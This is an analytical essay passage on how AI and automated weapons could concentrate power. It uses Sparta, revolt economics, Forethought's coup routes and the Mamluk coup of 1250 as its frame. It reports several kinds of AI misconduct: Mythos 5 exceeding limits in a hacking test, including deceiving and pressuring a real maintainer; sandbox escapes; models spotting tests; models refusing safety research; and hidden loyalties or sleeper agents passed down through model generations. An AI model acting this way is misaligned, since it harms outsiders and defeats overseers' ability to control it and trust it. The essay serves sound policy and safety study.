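The index covers only part of the economy. It leaves out jobs that involve working in a team or dealing directly with a client, so it is a poor guide to teaching or management. Its most important omission is physical work. Designing a house on a screen doesn't require the physical skills needed to build it, and Carvalho's self-sufficient families would need robots that could farm, cook and repair things reliably. The index also doesn't measure how many workers employers have replaced.

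Helots worked as farm workers and servants, almost exactly the kind of work that the index leaves out. Rulers with today's AI would still need people for most of these jobs, but they could already do without some of their designers, programmers and analysts. Educated office workers may therefore be the first to lose the influence that comes from being needed. In most countries they have had more of this influence than farm labourers.

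## Automated armies: rule that does not depend on the subjects' arms

Oil can free a ruler from his subjects' taxes, but he still has to pay people to carry guns. Bahrain's government hired foreigners to do this, and Sparta freed helots who fought for it. Both had to consider what these men might do with their weapons. A ruler whose weapons could patrol, choose targets and fire without a human operator would depend on far fewer people. We assume for now that such weapons would obey him, though nobody can take that for granted.

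### Soldiers who refuse and crowds who rise

Governments need soldiers and police, and Kulveit and colleagues think this restrains them. A government that badly mistreats its soldiers, or the part of the population they come from, risks a coup. The soldiers may also stand aside while somebody else overthrows it. Short of that, a unit or a single officer can refuse an order.

Revolt is the other check. People without a vote can still riot or hold mass protests, and rulers often make concessions to prevent this. The two checks support each other, since a crowd can rarely beat an army that is willing to fire on it. In Bahrain in 2011, the government's recruits obeyed, and the uprising failed.

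Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both checks. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd that included their relatives. Surveillance systems might identify a protest's organisers before it began, so the government would seldom have to fire on anyone.

The chance that soldiers will refuse an order mainly protects the groups that supply the soldiers. It did little for the helots, because the Spartiates who ruled them also policed them. The perioikoi had more to bargain with, and in the winter of 370/369 BC some ignored Sparta's call to arms.

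### Weapons and the vote

Aristotle thought that a city's weapons influenced its constitution. In the *Politics* he wrote that cavalry suited a narrow oligarchy, because only the rich could keep horses, and that heavy infantry suited a somewhat broader one. He thought light troops and warships favoured democracy. Democratic Athens relied on a fleet that its poorer citizens rowed.

In a modern version of the argument, a few medieval lords could hold down a countryside full of peasants because armoured horsemen were expensive. Guns made numbers count for more, and after revolutionary France conscripted its young men in the 1790s, governments came to need huge numbers of ordinary people as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's related claim that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them for soldiers, taxes and work.

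Critics reply that soldiers did not win rights through numbers alone. A peasant with a musket and a few weeks' drill was easy to replace, and Napoleon conscripted enormous armies without giving the conscripts much say in government. Pikemen, archers and gunners had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, roughly three centuries before mass democracy. On this view, rulers had to bargain with men of middling wealth who owned good weapons, trained with them and were organised enough to make demands. The citizens who fought as hoplites for Athens are the usual example.

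Sparta mostly supports the critics. Its citizen hoplites shared power, while the more numerous light-armed helots had none. When Sparta later gave helots hoplite weapons, it rewarded them with freedom but not a vote. The perioikoi don't fit either account well, because they fought as hoplites and still had no vote in Sparta. Living in separate towns must have made it hard for them to bargain together. Armed men seem most likely to win a share of power when they can act together and the rulers cannot replace them.

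If ordinary people got their political power from mass armies, machine soldiers would take it away from nearly everyone. If that power depended more on citizens' skill and weapons than on their numbers, the effect would depend largely on who can own the new weapons. An engineer can build a deadly drone in a small workshop, but only a few companies can train the most capable AI models.

### How a small group could take power

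Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how AI could help a few people, or even one person, seize control of a state. It concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Plotters have sometimes needed only a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army did not intervene. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Plotters have also had to approach people who might report them, which is how the ephors caught Cinadon, but a plotter with obedient machines would not have to recruit anyone.

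The report identifies three risk factors. Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally. Someone could build systems that are secretly loyal to him. And a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves.

Machines could become too obedient to one leader without anyone plotting it. Forethought imagines a government that buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. The robots then obey some illegal orders, including ones that could help the head of state carry out a coup.

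Exclusive access could also develop gradually. Rising costs may leave fewer organisations able to train the most capable models, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. If companies automate AI research, the first to do so could pull far ahead. It would also need fewer of the researchers who now use its best models and might notice what an executive was doing with them. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could perhaps afford to run millions or billions of expert-level AI copies, if AI were by then as efficient as the human brain.

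These risk factors lead to several routes to power, and Forethought proposes a rule against each.

| Route | How it would work | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience to one leader | A head of state or commander orders military machines to seize power | No one person controls enough machines for a coup |
| Hidden loyalty | Military machines secretly obey someone outside the chain of command | The army uses AI from several independent developers |
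| Hacking | Someone with much better hacking tools disables some machines and takes over others | Defenders use AI to find and fix weaknesses before the army relies on the machines |
| Secret build-up | An official or company executive uses AI and robots to build a private force | Several parts of government oversee weapons development |
| Conventional coup or gradual takeover | A leader uses superior AI for propaganda, strategy and surveillance | Developers share these capabilities widely, and government AI does not serve a party |

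A conventional coup might not need robot soldiers. Coups often succeed because people think they have already succeeded. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, plotters who controlled it could tell all of them at once that the rest of the army supported the coup.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, illustrates how little space a private force might take up. An armed drone the size of a large beetle would fill about 16 cubic centimetres. Ten billion of them, more than one for every person alive, would fill 160,000 cubic metres, and a large aircraft hangar holds about 250,000. Obtaining ten billion batteries, motors and explosive charges without anyone noticing would be harder than finding a hangar. Forethought answers that robots could do the manufacturing, which would require a largely automated industry to exist already.

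Machines that openly obey one leader seem the most likely route because they require the least secrecy. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he could publicly demand machines that obey him and justify this as civilian control.

### When a revolt pays

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Acemoglu and Robinson ask when people without political power would gain by revolting. In their model, a small rich group takes a share θ of all income, and everyone else, the citizens, gets 1 − θ. A revolt destroys a share μ of the economy, and the citizens divide the remaining 1 − μ. They gain from revolt if 1 − μ is larger than 1 − θ, that is, if θ is larger than μ.

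In the model, every revolt succeeds. Automated forces would make success much less likely. The condition for revolt is easy to extend to allow for failure, though Acemoglu and Robinson do not do it this way. Let q be the chance of success, and suppose that failed rebels end up with nothing. A revolt is then worth q(1 − μ) to the citizens on average, so it is worthwhile only if q is larger than (1 − θ)/(1 − μ). The figures in the table are for a revolt that would destroy a fifth of the economy.

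| Share the rich take (θ) | Share left for citizens | Revolt pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 30% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 98% | 2% | 2.5% |

Automation would give citizens more reason to revolt and less chance of winning. Suppose the rich take 50% and a revolt has a 40% chance of success. Nobody revolts, because a revolt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 62.5%. Machines then raise the share of the rich to 90% and cut the chance of success to 10%. There is still no revolt, although the citizens have lost four-fifths of their share.

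Rulers can also pay people not to revolt. They must leave citizens at least q(1 − μ) of output, which is 16% if a revolt has a 20% chance of success. Rulers who took 90% would need to hand back 6% of total output, or about a fifteenth of their own income. If the chance of success fell to 5%, a 4% share would be enough, which would still give everyone about $20,000 in an economy that produced $500,000 per person. At a 1% chance, the share would be only 0.8%, or $4,000 per person. Fear of revolt would then no longer guarantee people a decent life, and they would depend on the rulers' goodwill.

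These figures probably exaggerate how willing comfortable people would be to revolt, since few would risk everything they had for a modest chance of becoming rich. They also leave out revolts over freedom or religion, which may have little to do with income. The assumption that failed rebels get nothing is harsh. In discussing who would join a revolt, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that failed rebels keep their income minus a cost, and the rebels on Mount Ithome left with their lives. But a government that could identify everyone who took part could punish them much more thoroughly than Sparta could.

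The share of output that a revolt would destroy matters as much as its chance of success. Helots could have gone on farming without the Spartiates, so a successful revolt would soon have left them better off. People who overthrew the owners of an automated economy might find that the machines no longer worked, because the owners had locked or erased the software. If a revolt would destroy 95% of output, it would leave the rebels worse off even if it were certain to succeed and the owners were taking 90%.

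So far the model treats the citizens as one person, but each of them gains from a successful revolt whether or not he takes part, so each would rather let others take the risk. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement in Vietnam, dealt with this problem. It gave land to peasants who cooperated, although communists preferred collective farms, and it worked through existing friendship groups and insurance clubs. An automated state could watch such groups closely. Rebels might also have little to hand out, because robots and data centres are harder than land to divide among supporters.

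Acemoglu and Robinson think rulers gave people the vote because promises of money were not believable. The threat of revolt usually passes, and rulers can then stop paying, but the vote is harder to take back. In his lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2024), Acemoglu compares such concessions with repression. If concessions would cost the rich 30% of their income and repression 40%, they make concessions. If machines cut the cost of repression to 10%, they repress. In the model, greater inequality also makes the rich more willing to use force, because poorer voters would tax them more heavily. Automation could therefore make repression cheaper and more tempting.

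Most of the moves to democracy in nineteenth-century Europe and twentieth-century Latin America came during social unrest, which fits the theory. Acemoglu notes that much work remains and lists rival explanations. Some elites may have extended the vote because of conflicts among themselves, and others because they profited from investing in a more skilled population. Automated soldiers would not directly affect either motive, but automated workers would remove much of the profit from investing in people's skills.

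### How long such a regime might last

A ruler's human supporters can die, change their minds or ask for more. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a ruler with a loyal AI system could save a copy of it and keep replacing his workforce with new copies. They compare this to how written constitutions and scriptures help institutions survive for centuries. Cameras and reliable lie detection could also help him find opponents.

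An army of AI copies would not shrink as Sparta's citizen body did. A regime that lost half its machines in a disaster could replace them as fast as its factories allowed.

The ruler would still grow old, unless medicine prevented it, and his heirs might fight over the machines. Autocrats also tend to make bad decisions because nobody dares to contradict them, and an AI adviser chosen for its loyalty might make this worse. The saved copy would also become outdated, and each time he replaced it with a more capable model, he would have to make sure again that the new one was loyal. So it seems plausible that automation would make autocracies last longer, but much less certain that one could last indefinitely.

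### Rival states and divided owners

A foreign army ended Spartan rule in Messenia, and rival states could also threaten rulers who rely on automated armies. A government that had disarmed its people would have few other forces to defend it if an enemy disabled its machines. Its subjects might help the invader, as the men of Caryae did when they guided the Thebans into Laconia.

But rivalry between countries is also one of the main reasons to automate. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on humans for defence to fall behind those that hand more power to AI. Not every invader would free the subjects, and most of Sparta's later enemies did not free the helots. A country that wanted only another's mines and data centres might have no use for the inhabitants. If the rulers had nuclear weapons, few governments would risk invading.

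Rivals might not stay closely matched for long either. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two economies on the same accelerating path, with one ahead by one unit of time. If output at time *t* is *e* to the power *t*², the leader is about 20 times as large as the follower at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2. No real economy has behaved like this for long, but the example shows how a small lead could become overwhelming. A country that saw itself falling behind might attack while it still could.

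The owners of the machines could turn against each other. If a president, several generals and a few company executives each controlled part of the force, any of them who tried to seize power would have to fight the rest. Forethought proposes dividing control for this reason.

Such quarrels may not help anyone else. The Spartan regent Pausanias offered helots freedom and citizenship because he wanted them to join his revolt. Someone in his position who had his own drones would have less reason to offer ordinary people anything. The subjects might gain from a deadlock that left room for courts and elections, but they could also be caught in a war between machines.

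### The people that machines still need

An automated army depends on mines, chip factories, power stations and repair shops, often in several countries. Workers in any of these could strike, and a foreign government could stop deliveries. Forethought expects robots to eventually do much of this work. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

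Plotters might seize a capital with weapons that other people had already built. But to keep power, they would need fuel, spare parts and replacements for years, and their suppliers would have some influence over them. A ruler who planned ahead could stockpile supplies, though machines and software still wear out or become obsolete.

It is also unclear how well machines could hold a country whose people did not accept the government. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan resisted much stronger armies for years. A drone can kill a saboteur, but it can't persuade his neighbours to go to work or report the next one. Such cooperation matters a great deal to rulers who live off taxes and wages, but rulers who needed only mines, factories and power lines could try to guard those and ignore the population.

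Ruling a hostile population with an automated army would still be difficult. Cables and pipelines run for thousands of kilometres, and a large population could cut them faster than anyone could repair them. The rulers might have to win people over, pay them or drive them away. They would be much less likely to drive out people whose work they still needed. It would therefore be more dangerous for people to lose influence over the economy and the army at the same time than to lose either alone.

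### Military automation in 2026

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the country's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army is also creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

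The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress must pass a law to create a new combatant command, but the memo adds that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

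The memo calls for cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers. An unmanned drone can still have a remote human pilot, so this is not in itself a plan for soldiers that need no people. The memo also calls for new career fields in robotics, which suggests that the armed forces expect to need many specialists. For now, military automation may give skilled technicians more influence and ordinary infantry less.

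Hegseth named the planning team Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. The comparison also leaves out a political difference. Longbows were cheap, but using one well took years of practice, so English kings needed a large supply of trained commoners. A self-flying drone would also be cheap, but it would not need a trained operator.

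AI already helps choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials blamed old intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

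People still fired the weapons and could in principle have refused. But refusing requires time to think and some knowledge of the target, and an officer who approves a long list of targets that software has prepared may have little of either. Human judgement could therefore weaken as a check well before machines replace the officers.

### Could rules prevent it?

Forethought wants developers and governments to adopt safeguards before AI can give much help to a coup. Developers would train their systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security. They would keep records of how people inside the company used the systems, and let outside auditors inspect the models and their training data. Security measures would have to stop senior executives as well as foreign spies. Governments would avoid putting all advanced AI development in one project unless this was necessary to reduce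 other risks.

Training machines to obey the law is difficult. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may give opposite orders and each call the other's illegal. A robot that can refuse orders has to decide which order is legal, often without knowing all the facts. Generals may not want a weapon that can refuse their orders in a war. But a robot that always obeys its commander would remove the check that human soldiers provide because they can refuse.

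Dividing control over the machines looks more reliable, because it doesn't require the machines to understand constitutional law. An order might need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to block it. This would slow decisions down, and speed is one of the main reasons to automate. The Pentagon's plan to bring scattered drone programmes under one headquarters may make good military sense, but it would also make it more important to know how many people have to agree before the machines act.

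A leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove these safeguards first. Forethought replies that the leader could not change some of them alone, such as the terms of a contract with an AI company, and that other powerful people would have reason to defend the rest. Many leaders might also never attempt a coup without an easy opportunity. The point about contracts is weaker, because a determined head of state could put heavy pressure on a company to change one.

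*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even a binding treaty might cover only war and leave governments free to use the same machines as police at home.

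## Whether the replacements would obey: Egypt's Mamluks and AI systems

A ruler who replaces soldiers who might disobey him still has to trust the replacements. In the thirteenth century the sultans of Egypt trusted the Mamluks, foreign slaves whom they bought as boys and trained for years to be loyal. In 1250 some of these soldiers killed their sultan, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517.

### How the sultans made their soldiers

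*Mamluk* means "owned" in Arabic. The Abbasid caliphs, who governed much of the Islamic world from Iraq, built armies of Turkish slave soldiers in the ninth century because they did not trust their free troops. But between 861 and 870, these soldiers killed or deposed four caliphs. Later rulers kept buying such men anyway, because few others could shoot so well from horseback and rival rulers had slave soldiers too.

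Al-Salih Ayyub, a great-nephew of Saladin, became sultan of Egypt in 1240. His family, the Ayyubids, had divided its lands among brothers and cousins who often fought one another. In 1239 most of al-Salih's troops had deserted him and a cousin had taken him prisoner, but a few dozen of his mamluks stayed with him. As sultan he bought many more, perhaps a thousand. Most were Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, where the Mongol conquests had filled the slave markets with captives. He housed his best regiment on an island in the Nile. Its men became known as the Bahriyya, from an Arabic word for the river.

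A Mamluk arrived as an enslaved boy with no relatives in Egypt and no Arabic. His teachers converted him to Islam, then drilled him for years in riding, archery and the lance. The sultan then freed him and gave him a horse and weapons. The most successful Mamluks became officers with the right to collect the taxes from a piece of land. When an officer died, this right went back to the state. His sons could not normally join the regiments, because they were freeborn Muslims and Islamic law forbade enslaving them.

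Egypt's farmers had long played little part in its wars, so the mamluks mostly replaced free Kurdish and Turkish horsemen. Those horsemen had their own families and patrons and could join one of the sultan's cousins, while a mamluk owed his whole career to one master.

### The coup of 1250

King Louis IX of France landed in Egypt with a crusading army in June 1249. Al-Salih, who was already ill, died in November. His widow, Shajar al-Durr, a former slave, hid his death with the help of a few senior men, and together they kept issuing orders in his name. The Bahriyya did much to beat the crusaders at Mansura the following February, and in April the Egyptians captured Louis and what was left of his army.

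By then al-Salih's son Turanshah had arrived from a distant province with his own followers, and he began giving them offices that his father's men held or expected. Chroniclers say that he got drunk one night, cut the tops off some candles with his sword and said he would do the same to the Bahriyya. The chroniclers wrote under Mamluk rule and had good reason to make him look dangerous, but the quarrel over offices is easy to believe. On 2 May a group of the Bahriyya killed him.

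At first the officers kept up an appearance of continuity. They put Shajar al-Durr on the throne, then Aybak, one of al-Salih's other mamluks, who married her. They then installed an Ayyubid child as sultan alongside him. But the victors soon turned on each other. In 1254 Aybak had the leader of the Bahriyya murdered, and hundreds of its men fled abroad. In 1260 a Mamluk army defeated the Mongols in Palestine. On the way home Baybars, a member of the Bahriyya, helped murder the sultan who had led the army and took his place.

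By one count, 47 sultans ruled in the 267 years to 1517, an average of less than six years each. Individual sultans were insecure, but the Mamluks as a group kept power until the Ottoman Turks conquered Egypt. They could replace their losses, even after the Black Death, as long as merchants had boys to sell. Sparta's citizens had no such supply, because they relied on their own sons and then disqualified many of them.

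### Why careful training failed

According to David Ayalon, a historian of the Mamluks, a mamluk was strongly loyal to the master who had bought and freed him and to the comrades who had served that master with him. Neither loyalty extended to the master's son.

By this account, the training worked as al-Salih wanted while he lived. His regiment never turned on him, and it saved his state in the months after his death. But he had taught his men to be loyal to him and not to his dynasty. When Turanshah inherited the army, its men had no personal tie to him, and he then threatened their position.

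Later sultans, who had been mamluks themselves, did not solve the problem either. A new sultan usually bought his own men and pushed out his predecessor's, who resented it. Sons who inherited the throne were often figureheads whom the senior officers removed when it suited them. Sultan Qalawun's family was a partial exception. Its members held the throne for most of the century after 1279, though many had little power.

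Al-Salih had also housed his best soldiers together on an island, which made them a better regiment but must have made it easier for them to plan a murder. No other force near the royal camp in May 1250 was strong enough to stop them. Sparta, by contrast, usually kept other troops beside the helots it armed.

Amalia Levanoni, another historian of the Mamluks, argues that discipline declined in the early fourteenth century because Sultan al-Nasir Muhammad paid and promoted new recruits quickly instead of making them wait. A ruler who needs soldiers quickly may not give them the training meant to make them obey.

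### How far the comparison goes

Some writers on AI cite the Mamluk coup of 1250 as a precedent for an AI takeover. In both cases, people create a new class of servants, train them at length to obey, and give them more and more work because they do it well. The servants seize power when the state is in trouble and its leaders depend on them. Mamluks later controlled the buying and training of new ones, much as AI systems might train their successors.

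One objection is that the coup is weak evidence about how likely an AI system is to revolt, because mamluks were people. They wanted land and high office, and they feared that Turanshah would take both away and perhaps kill them. Their training had to overcome ambitions that any young man might have, whereas an AI system has such ambitions only if its training produces them.

Many slave armies also stayed loyal, but coups get more attention than long periods of obedience. Nearly every major Muslim dynasty used slave soldiers at some time. The janissaries, whom the Ottoman sultans took as boys from Christian families, served for more than two centuries before they first killed a sultan, in 1622. They deposed several others but never replaced the dynasty, partly because the Ottomans had other troops to use against them. Armies of free men carry out coups too. The Mamluk case shows that long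 and careful training can fail, but a single case can't establish how often it does.

In one respect, the comparison may understate the danger of AI systems taking power. When the Ayyubids lost Egypt, most Egyptians exchanged one group of foreign military rulers for another, and under the Mamluks Cairo became one of the largest and richest cities in the world. The Mamluks needed farmers to pay taxes and craftsmen to make their weapons, but AI systems that took control of an automated economy might not need any people.

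### A model that went too far

An AI system could fail its owner by pursuing its own aims, by secretly serving somebody else, or by remaining partly under the influence of the company that made it. There is now a good deal of evidence of AI systems going beyond their instructions, most of it from tests of computer hacking.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the open internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer spotted the code, and AISI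 found no evidence of real harm.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, but the model sometimes broke the rules even when its instructions were correct.

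Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that it did so to complete the task. This is very different from the Bahriyya's motive, and in a way it weakens the objection that machines lack human ambitions. A commander whose drones crossed a border because that was the quickest way to carry out a mission could end up at war, even if the drones had no ambitions.

One of the agents in the exercise also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AI agents may be able to cooperate after reading a note, without the years the Bahriyya had on their island to learn to trust each other.

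In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 now usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked every time they let it carry on with the task. Even after they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

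The model often justified this by concluding, on inadequate evidence, that the maintainer was a simulated character. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified favoured carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training made the model too eager to finish its tasks, although they had no access to details of the training.

These results should worry anyone who plans to test robot soldiers by questioning them. A machine might answer every question about the laws of war correctly and still break those laws on a difficult mission. It might also reason its way to the false conclusion that a real crowd was part of an exercise.

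### Better behaviour, or better at spotting tests?

Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver an attack on an outsider. When a model held back, they also looked at the reasons stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
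| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Historians face a similar problem with the helots, who may have stayed quiet for long periods because they accepted Spartan rule or only because they saw no way to end it. Unlike historians, AISI's researchers could read their subjects' reasoning, though they warn that it may not faithfully record why a model acted.

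GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a correct statement that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have attacked because it had worked out that nobody could get hurt.

Anthropic's own tests also show a large improvement. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a model. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports the decline.

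Newer models are better at recognising tests, however, which makes the improvement hard to judge. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment (whether it follows its developers' intentions) was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they realised they were being tested.

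Anthropic has tried to measure how often this awareness affects what a model does, using tools that examine its internal workings. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to figures the blogger cheema (2026) collects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. But Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Until somebody measures this, the fall from 39% to 3.1% is encouraging but weak evidence about what would happen in a real emergency.

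Other evidence is more reassuring. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four earlier models working as coding assistants would sabotage safety research, and confirmed no cases. Two of the models often refused to take part in safety-related research at all, which is also a kind of disobedience, but easy to notice. After four cases in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic used Claude to search 9.2 million transcripts for others and found none of similar severity. This may be the only practical way to read so many transcripts, but it relies on one Claude model to report the misconduct of another.

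The incidents still led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low", in the September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

A low failure rate also protects a ruler less if his soldiers are all copies of one model. Suppose each of 10,000 human soldiers has a 3% chance of disobeying in a crisis, independently of the others. About 300 will disobey, and the other 9,700 can deal with them. If 10,000 robots run the same model and see the same situation, they may all obey or all disobey, so there could be a 3% chance of losing the whole force at once. Both cases are simplified, since real soldiers influence each other and real robots would see different things. But a ruler who bought all his machines from one maker would repeat al-Salih's mistake of putting his best soldiers on one island.

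### Secret loyalties

A machine might also pass every test because it does follow instructions, but from someone other than its owner. Forethought compares this kind of secret loyalty to that of a human spy.

The leaders of AI companies are best placed to make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves, especially if AI has already replaced most of their staff. A chief executive could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successor, and so on until one of its descendants was running military robots, and no other human would need to know. Because one model can supply an entire workforce, the executive would have to corrupt only a few systems.

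Researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents", models with hidden behavior that appears only when a particular condition is met. No one has shown a secret loyalty that lasted through several generations of real products. It would have to survive each round of retraining, and auditors would have another chance to find it in every new model.

Suppose an audit finds a secret loyalty half the time. If five generations each go through an independent audit, the chance that all five audits miss it is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But if every auditor uses the same method and that method can't detect the loyalty, repeating the audit doesn't help. Forethought warns that detection could be very difficult if the company is far ahead of the people inspecting it.

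A coup plotter could also be wrong about whether his AI systems are loyal. Forethought imagines a group that seizes power in a coup using AI systems that only seem loyal to it, and that later take power for themselves. Leaders are unlikely to attempt a coup with obviously unreliable systems, so the greatest danger would come from models that had behaved perfectly until then.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

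The maker of an AI system can influence it openly, through the limits it trains into a model or writes into a contract. A dispute over such limits led to a court case in the United States in 2026. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

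On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

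The government's worry is reasonable in principle. No army wants a weapon that its supplier could restrict or alter during a war. For a commander, a model that partly obeys its maker is a little like a regiment still loyal to the man who trained it. Voters can also remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Forethought fears that AI executives could secretly hold this kind of influence over models.

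But the uses Anthropic wanted to rule out, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, matter a great deal to ordinary people. If these technologies can replace soldiers and police who might refuse orders, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks left. It is a poor substitute for a soldier's refusal, because a company's managers are unelected, have commercial interests and decide for every copy of an AI system at once.

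The dispute also suggests how a head of state might put pressure on a company that insisted on such limits. A supplier given a designation like this one loses business, and its competitors have a reason to ask for less. A government could also turn to a supplier that set no conditions, or run a model on its own computers, where the maker could no longer change it. The model would still have whatever the maker had trained into it, so the government would also want to inspect or control the training.

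### Too little obedience and too much

Disobedient machines would endanger rulers along with everyone else. Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of autonomous AI. Laws work by threatening people with penalties, and an algorithm does not respond to threats. As governments build AI into surveillance, security and ordinary administration, they come to depend on systems they can't hold to account.

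He probably underrates what a state can do without the law. A dictator who distrusts a system can send men to cut its power instead of going to court. But he needs to still have such men and to be able to govern without the system, and a ruler who had automated his army and ministries might meet neither condition. This risk gives even a selfish ruler a reason to automate slowly and keep some human soldiers, which would also protect his subjects.

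Perfectly obedient machines would remove that reason for caution, along with the human soldier's power to refuse. So research that makes AI systems more reliable could make a small ruling group more secure, unless the systems also learn to refuse some of that group's orders.

It is hard to teach a machine to refuse the right orders. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe cases of models sabotaging code, mislabelling data, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers, and they count all four as failures. A model that assists fraud is too obedient. One that coaches a whistleblower acts against the organisation it works for, which many people would admire in a human employee if the organisation was breaking the law.

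Mythos 5 shows how both faults could occur in the same machine. It ignored limits in order to finish the task AISI had set. A robot with this fault might persist in carrying out an unlawful order and also ignore a later order to stop.

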